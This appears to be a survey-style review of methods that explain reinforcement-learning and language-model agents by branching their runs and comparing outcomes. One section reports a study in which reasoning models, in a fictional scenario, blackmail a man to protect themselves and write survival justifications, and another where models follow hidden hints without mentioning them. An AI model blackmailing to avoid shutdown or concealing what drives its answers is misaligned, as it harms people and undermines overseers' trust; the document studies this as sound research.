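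Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because they consider it the most likely alternative, and often the most informative one for non-experts. The algorithm can also use the worst action or one the user picks. Seven steps is a compromise, because a shorter video may end before any difference appears and a longer one depends more on situations that come up later.

Nobody would watch a pair of videos for every state, so COViz ranks the states with a version of the DISAGREEMENTS score:

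Im(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

The state s_p is where the agent is seven steps later on its real path, and s_q is where it is after the forced action. In the user studies, COViz showed each agent's four highest-ranked pairs and limited how much they could overlap.

Amitai and colleagues describe this score as the estimated loss from choosing the alternative, but the score leaves out the rewards the agent collects on the way. Suppose the car's alternative route crosses a bridge with a 5-point toll, and both routes reach the same place at the same time. The last states are then equally good, so the score is zero, even though the bridge route earns 5 points less. A complete comparison would add the discounted rewards along each path to the discounted value of its last state. The omission could easily matter on the highway, where some agents earned most of their reward by changing lanes.

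### Two highway studies

The test used three agents that drove on a busy motorway with different rewards. All of them lost 3 points for a collision.

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Rightmost lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Participants watched four situations for each agent and then judged which of two rewards it cared about more, such as high speed or changing lanes. Amitai and colleagues compared COViz with reward decomposition, which they showed as a bar chart of the three rewards. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw only one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw COViz, the chart and the combination, each with a different agent. (These numbers leave out people who failed an attention check or rushed.)

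| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than every other condition in both studies. COViz and the bar chart did not differ significantly in either. Amitai and colleagues report no test of COViz against the clips alone, and with about 30 people in each group, the 11-point difference between them could be due to chance.

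It is also unclear how the scores compare with guessing. The paper's sample question offers two rewards to choose from. With two options, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only the combination would have beaten it. However, Amitai and colleagues write that COViz and the chart each did better than random. That would be possible if participants had a third option, such as saying the agent cared about both rewards equally.

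The two explanations plausibly help each other because they provide different information. A COViz video might show the real car in the right-hand lane and the alternative car one lane to the left, but not whether the agent values being in that lane or changing lanes. The chart separates these values but doesn't show what the agent does to earn them. In the first study, the combination helped most with agent 1, which has to change lanes to reach the rightmost lane and so appears to value both.

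However, the videos may not explain all of the improvement from 45% to 64%. The chart on its own seems to have shown only the chosen action, whereas the combined version had bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, so the extra bars could have helped too. Testing a group that saw both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much they contributed.

Another weakness of the second study is that the combination always came last, after participants had practised the task twice. The first study didn't have this problem and produced almost the same scores, so practice probably made little difference.

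The combination helped participants most in the second study, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last and 28 ranked COViz first, even though COViz produced the fewest correct answers. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination was too much to take in, and one participant called it too confusing. In the first study, the people who saw only clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but had the lowest accuracy. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, but they give no reason to treat satisfaction as a sign of understanding.

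### When the agent returns to its path

Amitai and colleagues also tried using the difference in Q-values to choose which states to show, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This didn't work because the agent usually went straight back to what it had been doing after the forced action, so the two videos were almost identical. For example, if a car is about to move into the right-hand lane and COViz makes it wait for one step, it changes lanes a moment later.

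This seems odd at first sight, because a Q-value already accounts for the agent's recovery. If the car rejoins its old path exactly, a true difference in Q-values can come only from rewards gained or lost before rejoining. If it rejoins slightly late, the delay might raise the risk of a crash that didn't happen in this rollout. Or the agent's Q-values might be wrong. The video looks the same in all these cases, so a high importance score doesn't guarantee that there is anything to see.

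Amitai and colleagues point out that the problem depends on the domain. For example, a car that misses its motorway exit can't correct the mistake a second later.

The last-state score avoids identical videos by selecting the pairs whose outcomes differ most in value. But four extreme cases from 200 games may not show how the agent usually drives. Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with states sampled at random from the agent's runs, so that common situations came up more often. In the informative states, all the explanations helped about equally. In the less informative ones, participants who saw only COViz or only the chart did worse than chance, and only those who saw both did better than chance. An accurate video of an alternative trajectory can therefore be useless if it shows the wrong moment.

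They propose forcing a whole sequence of actions instead, but did not test this. A car forced to wait for five steps could miss its gap in the traffic and stay in the wrong lane, which a viewer would notice. But a longer forced sequence shows less of the agent's own behaviour. If COViz forced five of the seven steps, the policy would control only the last two.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, had already let users propose such sequences a year earlier. Their system compares the two paths in words. It does this with a separate model for each source of reward c, trained alongside the agent:

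U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ maxₐ′ U_c(s′,a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c alone and s′ is the next state. The system averages U_c along each path and might report that going up would take the robot close to the stairs, where it could fall. The maximum in the formula means that U_c is calculated as if the robot headed for the stairs as directly as it could, so U_c measures how easily the robot could reach them, not how likely its policy is to take it there.

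In a user study, people who read these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who read other standard kinds. This is encouraging for explanations that compare paths, but like the highway charts, these explanations also contained information about rewards, so the result doesn't show how much people learned from the alternative path itself.

### Showing the agent in unfamiliar places

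After a single forced action, an agent usually stays close to its normal route. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) moved the agent much further away in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, because a developer who has watched an agent succeed in training still needs to know what it will do when conditions change. If the agent always starts in the same place and takes the same route, even the best clips from training will show only that route.

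Their method has four steps:

1. The agent runs in its training environment and stops at a random point.
2. A separate exploration policy takes control for a fixed number of steps and steers it somewhere unusual.
3. The agent's own policy takes over again.
4. The user watches what it does from there.

Steering the agent to a state with ordinary actions guarantees that the state is reachable, at least in the training environment. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but many random states could never occur.

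This guarantee also limits what the videos can reveal. Frost and colleagues discuss five kinds of change, which the table applies to the car.

| Change after training | Example | What the videos can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A new starting point that the agent could have reached in training | Trips start in another district | How the agent behaves there |
| A starting point it could not have reached | Trips start on an island with no bridge | Probably nothing useful |
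| Altered surroundings that look much the same to the agent | Someone has removed a fence | How the agent behaves, if it really ignores the difference |
| New dynamics everywhere | Ice covers every road | Probably nothing useful |
| New dynamics in a few places | One bend is icy | What the agent does after a skid, but not the skid itself |

Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind of change. Training videos are a particularly unreliable guide to how the agent will act without the fence, because a neural network can react to details that seem irrelevant to people. A developer would have to test the agent without the fence to find out, and would then no longer need the videos.

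The experiment used a grid of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one of the rooms. One group saw random runs, another saw runs containing the states where the policy had the lowest entropy, and a third saw runs that continued after exploration. Every participant then answered ten questions.

In the first task, people watched the agent in a room where it usually failed and picked which of three videos showed what it actually did next. In the second, they predicted whether an agent would reach the goal.

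| Videos | Correct continuation | Correct prediction of success |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63.2% |
| Low-entropy states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| After exploration | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The exploration group's lead in the first task is statistically significant, even with only ten people per group. But guessing would give 33.3%, so that group did about as well as if they had seen no videos. The other two groups did far worse than guessing, which means the ordinary videos misled them.

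One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The exploration videos seem to have corrected this belief without teaching people how this agent failed. Even that correction would be valuable to a developer deciding whether to release an agent.

In the second task, the three groups did not differ significantly, and none did well. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If the questions were spread evenly across the rooms, always answering "it will fail" would have been right about 75% of the time.

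The conditions were also unusually favourable. Frost and colleagues wrote an exploration policy by hand that could steer the agent to any reachable state with equal probability, including those in the test room. Such a policy would be hard to write for a car in a real city, and a learned one might miss the places that matter. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the method with developers, who have more time and experience than online workers.

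### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Both methods are several years old and were tested only in a simple driving simulator and a small grid. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the basic COViz test, in which people compare one agent's real path with what happens after a forced action, but several recent studies have tested something similar.

The closest study is *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), which compared an agent's old policy with an updated one. Its 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each update, most participants saw both policies play side by side. One group watched them on the board where they had given the corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group was told only that the agent had changed.

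Some updates made the agent worse on average across 18 boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference judged these updates correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. When an update had helped, however, people who saw the board they had corrected did better on questions about that board alone, with 89.8% of answers correct compared with 77.7% in the largest-difference group. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

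This fits the experience with COViz, where the choice of starting state mattered a lot. But showing only the board with the largest difference can mislead people. If a new policy is one point better on 17 boards and ten points worse on the last, it is better on average, but people will see only the board where it does worse.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that write software. Sixteen people each supplied a recording of their own session with such an agent. They then read replays of part of that session, in which three different agents, their names hidden, worked with a simulated version of the user. Afterwards, 14 people ranked the agents differently from how they had predicted, and 10 changed their first choice.

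Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, so if people had chosen their second ranking at random, about 13 of the 16 would still have changed their order and about 11 their first choice. The study had no control group and no correct ranking, so it can't show whether people's judgements improved. Twelve participants did report learning that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their task.

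Other researchers doubt that people need to see the alternative path. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that knowing what the user wanted the agent to do doesn't explain why it did something else. Their method instead generates an image of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act as the user wanted.

They tested it with a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. People who saw the generated images correctly identified what had changed in 64.9% of their answers, compared with 26.5% for people who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. Guessing would be right one time in 16. The benefit was much clearer than the one COViz produced on its own, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The images also suit this task particularly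 well because they show the missing or misplaced object.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, answered "why not?" questions about teams of agents by working out the missing conditions from ordinary runs, without forcing any agent to act differently. Their explanations helped people answer questions about what the teams did.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model uses a driving simulator to test what would happen if a vehicle were forced to turn at a certain moment, or if another vehicle weren't there. The model can run several rounds of these tests before it writes an explanation. Across ten traffic scenarios, the simulations raised the explanations' correctness ratings by at least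 7.7% with each of the five language models tested. But another language model gave those ratings, so it's still unclear whether the explanations would help a passenger.

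## Branching the runs of language-model agents

Gyevnár and colleagues used a language model to explain how vehicles behave. Researchers also need to explain the behavior of language models themselves, and they can do this by branching a model's run and comparing the outcomes, as they do with a simulated car. Each step in the run is a sentence of the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or a search, command or click if it uses tools.

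In pure reasoning, returning to an earlier state is easy because the state is just the text so far. Deciding what counts as a different step is harder, since a model can make the same point in many ways. It is also harder to stop the model from returning to an idea the researcher has removed.

### Resampling from one sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The study used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences each.

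One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. Suppose the model then decides to check its result by converting the number to decimal, does the conversion and finds 19. Either the decision or the conversion could be the step that led to the right answer.

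One way to measure each sentence's effect on the answer is to stop the model after that sentence and make it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence, calculations shifted the answers most. But this method underestimates the effect of plans. If stopped just after writing its plan to convert the number, the model would probably still answer 20. The whole shift would then appear at the conversion, even if the plan made the conversion almost certain.

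Their main test lets the model finish its reasoning:

1. Keep the text before sentence Sᵢ, let the model write a new sentence Tᵢ and continue to a final answer. Repeat this 100 times.
2. Run another 100 continuations with Sᵢ left in place.
3. From the first set, keep only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for the whole dataset.
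4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

In symbols:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

A is the final answer with Sᵢ in place, A′ is the final answer after a replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The KL divergence D_KL is zero if both sets of rollouts have the same distribution of answers, and it increases as the distributions become more different. Suppose 80% of rollouts with the plan and 30% of rollouts without it end in 19, and all the others end in 20. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58.

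The filter in step 3 serves the same purpose as forbidding the original action in a game. Without it, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would look unimportant, because most of the replacements would repeat it. But few rollouts pass the filter for such a sentence. Both sets of rollouts are new, so the comparison includes the control that F and colleagues' test lacked.

The score has no sign, so a plan that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads it to the right answer. Chance also pushes the score up, because it can't fall below zero. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average.

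Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked, scored higher on average than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. For calculations, this reverses the result of the forced answers. As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling includes everything that follows.

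### Ideas that return after removal

A model may drop a sentence and make the same point a little later. The test then finds no effect, just as overriding a car's first chance to brake has no effect if the car brakes at the second. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling again whenever the idea comes back. They call the number of attempts needed to keep it out its resilience, and then measure importance using only the rollouts where it stays out:

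importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect itself. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest kind to remove, taking one to four attempts, and their importance scores were only 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed in half of its rollouts, a score of 0.003 would mean a change of about four percentage points. Planning sentences had the highest scores, whereas the simpler measure had shown little difference between the categories.

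Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are mostly justifications after the fact, and that this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second goes beyond what the test shows. Removing a sentence leaves the prompt unchanged, and the model may respond to a threat in the prompt without writing about it. Removing the threat from the prompt would be a more direct test.

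Their own work includes an example of such a silent influence. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. In 40 cases where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a search for one critical sentence would have found little. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, which suggests the hint made it less likely to reconsider.

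The high scores for planning also call for caution, because they may come partly from how the rollouts are selected. A rollout that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan to blackmail. If the researcher keeps only rollouts without such a plan, few of them will end in blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any influence.

Macar and colleagues also tested how the source of a replacement sentence changes the result. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or pointed out consequences. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other runs changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had a much larger effect, and for some meanings blackmail disappeared completely. The handwritten sentences often seemed out of place, and the model ignored or overrode them.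 A test that forces an action the agent would never have taken can therefore make a step look less important than it is.

### Correcting the turn where a task goes wrong

An agent that acts in an environment is harder to rewind, because the researcher must restore the environment as well as the text. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) restored ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by repeating the recorded actions. This reproduced the original outcome of all 420 runs collected from three Qwen3 models.

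ALFWorld comes with a solver that sees the whole environment and can work out L(s), the smallest number of turns needed to finish the task from state s. He and colleagues call an action a pivotal mistake if it makes this number larger:

L(sₜ₊₁) > L(sₜ)

If the task is to heat an egg and the agent picks up a tomato, it must put the tomato down first, so L increases. If the task becomes impossible, L is infinite.

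Of the 262 failed runs, 155 contained at least one pivotal mistake. The first mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of the 30 allowed. In the other 107 failures, the agent never moved further from its goal but still ran out of turns.

He and colleagues then replayed 72 failures of the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, four to eight times under each condition.

| Change at replay | Success rate | 95% interval |
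|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 3.8 to 13.0 |
| Model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 6.9% | 2.4 to 12.2 |
| Solver's action at a later turn | 17.2% | 8.3 to 27.5 |
| Solver's action at the pivotal turn | 59.0% | 48.3 to 69.8 |
| Mistake stays, solver's actions at the next two turns | 58.3% | 47.6 to 69.1 |

The row for a later turn, which serves as a control, covers only 51 of the runs. It shows that a correct action at just any point is not enough. The control runs had fewer turns left, but that probably matters little, because corrections at late pivotal turns worked about as well as corrections at early ones.

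In the last two rows, preventing the pivotal mistake and helping the agent recover from it worked equally well, so the agent failed both because it took the tomato and because it did not recover on its own. The solver has access to the location of everything, so its actions may have given the agent information that it could not have had.

Letting the model choose again didn't help because it nearly always made the same choice; the median probability of the mistaken action was 0.999. The explanation therefore depends on the foil, the alternative with which the mistake is compared. The mistake lowered the success rate by about 51 percentage points compared with the solver's action, but made no measurable difference compared with what the model would otherwise have done.

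For training, He and colleagues replaced the solver with a larger language model that reads a finished run and guesses where the agent went wrong. In 77.8% of failed runs, at least one guess was within one turn of a mistake the solver had identified. A small model trained on these guesses completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.6% when the guidance came at random turns. This is good evidence that the guesses are useful on average, but it doesn't show that any particular guess is right, because training can improve even if the larger model misjudges many runs.

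### Restoring the environment one step later

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *PIVOT*, where the pivot step is the first action after which the agent can no longer reach the goal in its remaining steps. They studied a small model that reads images and text, restored the environment to the moment before the pivot, and let the model continue once. As a negative control, they restored the environment one step later, after the mistake. The table shows how often the new continuation earned a higher return than the original one.

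| Task | Failed runs | Restored before the pivot | Restored one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 1,165 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| FrozenLake (avoiding holes) | 1,378 | 18.2% | 8.1% |
| Navigation in 3D rooms | 969 | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Robot arm | 2,898 | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| Reproducing an image in code | 1,727 | 22.4% | 16.2% |

Zhou and colleagues write in an appendix that the improvement collapses in all five tasks, but it hardly changed in navigation. The pivots in that task were less certain. Many marked a blocked move or a series of invalid actions, after which the agent might still have been able to reach the goal. The measure also treats any increase in return as an improvement, so a continuation that still fails but makes fewer invalid moves can qualify.

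In Sokoban, the drop is partly guaranteed by definition, because a solver has already established that the agent can't finish the puzzle in time after the pivot. The control therefore mostly checks the solver's labels. The more informative result is that even with a fresh chance to avoid the mistake, the model did better in only 3.3% of runs (about 38 of 1,165).

Although a second chance at the pivot rarely rescued the untrained model in Sokoban, training on pivots helped a lot there. Zhou and colleagues taught the model to predict the pivot from the record of a failed run, and used the predictions to adjust how it learned from its failures. Its success rate rose to 95%, compared with 82% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point. When they used random steps instead of the predicted pivots, the success rate was 75%.

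### One fork as a reward

Li and colleagues use rollouts directly as a training signal for an agent that fixes software bugs. For each run, they choose up to four steps, restore the code to its state at that moment, sample one different action and let the agent finish. The credit for the original action is:

Â = R(original run) − R(fork)

R is 1 if the final code passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1.

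In one of their examples, the agent read a test file at turn 3, found the number it had to change and fixed the bug. In the fork, it read the documentation instead, never found the number and failed. The credit for reading the test file was therefore 1. But Li and colleagues warn that a single pair of continuations does not establish what an action contributed. If the agent succeeded half the time whichever file it read, one pair in four would give a credit of 1 and one in four a credit of −1, even though the choice made no difference.

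Training can tolerate these errors because they tend to cancel out over as many as 96,000 forks. After training with forks, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware. A developer who wants to understand one run can't average over other runs, so they need many continuations from the same step.

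The choice of alternatives also matters more for explanation than for training. In a sample of 20,000 forks, 12% began with an immediately invalid action. Filtering these out barely changed the training results in a smaller experiment (36.4% of problems solved with the filter, 36.2% without). But telling a developer that the agent's command worked better than an invalid one would explain almost nothing.

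### Uncertain steps and steps that matter

Forking at every step takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for an easily computed sign of which steps are important. Li and colleagues fork only where the policy's entropy is above a threshold. Shen and colleagues also choose high-entropy states. Their search agent learned to answer questions more accurately than with the standard method, while updating on 72% fewer actions.

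To measure criticality itself, they vary an action and compute the spread of the final reward. After that action, the agent always chooses the most likely next word. This removes later randomness from the measurement, but it also changes the agent's behavior if it normally samples its words.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, keep the later randomness and measure it separately. They had seen a group of rollouts in which the model always responded in the same way, by declining to act because a tool was missing. The rewards still varied between 0 and 1, because of what happened in later turns. A training method that looks for mixed results would have kept this group, although the response that it was meant to improve hardly varied. They therefore split the variance of the reward z in context x into two parts:

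Var(z | x) = Varₐ Q(x,a) + Eₐ[Var(z | x,a)]

Q(x,a) is the average reward after taking action a in context x. The variance in reward has two parts, one from differences between actions and one from everything that happens afterwards. To estimate them, Chen and colleagues sample several actions in the same context and then several continuations of each action. They correct for the small number of continuations, because with four per action and a 50% chance of success each time, the actions' average rewards would have a variance of about 0.06 even if every action were equally good.

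Three invented cases show how the measures differ.

| Case | Entropy | Total variance | Variance due to the action | Better action's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely actions, each succeeds half the time | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 points |
| Two equally likely actions, one always succeeds and one always fails | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 points |
| The agent picks an action that always fails 99.9% of the time, and one that always succeeds 0.1% of the time | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100 points |

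Entropy and total variance are the same in the first two cases, although the choice matters only in the second. Splitting the variance distinguishes the two cases. But all three measures are close to zero in the third case, which resembles the confident mistakes that He and colleagues found in ALFWorld.

This is reasonable for methods that learn from an agent's own attempts, since they can't learn from actions the agent almost never tries. But a confident mistake may be the most important step in the run for someone who wants to know why the agent failed.

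Chen and colleagues call a state critical only if it meets three conditions. The reward must reflect how the action affects task success, some action must do better on average than the current policy, and the actions the model actually tries must differ in their average reward. The second condition excludes steps where the agent already takes the best action, even though such a step could explain why it succeeded.

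They tested the idea on tasks where a tool or a piece of information is missing at first. For each kind of task, they trained a Gemma model separately on its response before and after the missing item arrived.

| Missing item | Trained response | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14% | 9.5% |
| Tool | After it arrives | 0.0267 | 14% | 28.3% |
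| Information | Before it arrives | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Information | After it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both kinds of task, training worked better on the response with the higher variance. This is encouraging, but a random choice would pick the better response both times with probability one in four. Higher variance also didn't predict a larger improvement, since the largest variance went with a gain of only 3.8 points. For another model, Nemotron, training the response before the tool arrived raised accuracy by 4.4 points, so the best place to train seems to depend on the model as well as the task.

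### Deleting something the agent read

Replay can also be used for explanation without any training. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) asked which documents a search agent had relied on. They ran an agent on 1,000 questions. For each document it had read, they deleted only that document and replayed the run from that point, which gave 23,322 comparisons.

For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so the passage alone was not enough to answer the question. The agent used her name in its next search, which led it to the party.

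Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored each document by how much deleting it worsened the final answer, made the next search less successful and added turns. They compared this combined score with the usual measure of usefulness, which is how much the document improves an answer when a model reads it alone. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the documents seemed useless on their own, but the agent did worse without them.

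That share may be too high. A document counts as helpful if deleting it has any negative effect overall, even if the final answer stays the same. The researchers also did only one replay per document. They set the model to choose the most likely word every time, but they note that this does not make it perfectly deterministic. Replaying the runs without deleting anything would show how many of the differences come from the replay itself.

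### Runs that diverge too fast to compare

All these tests compare how the branches end. In November 2026, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tried to compare branches step by step in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, but had difficulty. They studied an agent that used live websites and received a list of the available actions on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinations, meaning that they were not on the list. For example, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

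Aghzal and colleagues wanted to use activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another to find out which of them cause an error. The method works best with two runs that differ in a single controlled way. To create such pairs, the researchers took steps where the agent had chosen a valid action and removed that action from the list of actions. The agent then hallucinated in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged so quickly that they were no longer comparable after one step.

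A test that compares average outcomes still works when branches diverge quickly, because the branches are meant to diverge. But fast divergence undermines explanations that compare two branches at a particular step, because by then the agent may be on a different page with a different history in each branch. Both kinds of comparison are also harder on live websites, which researchers usually can't return to an earlier state.

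Aghzal and colleagues found that, even within one step, a language-model agent often had more than one source for its action. When they corrupted the model's internal representation of the action list, the agent's decision changed only if the list was the sole source. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history.

Aghzal and colleagues had more success in preventing hallucinations than in explaining them. They found a direction in the model's activations that helped predict a hallucination before the model began to write its action. Shifting the activations along that direction corrected 85% of the hallucinations and disrupted 7% of the valid actions. Much of the effect disappeared when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently, and they describe the result as only a partial explanation of why the agent hallucinates.
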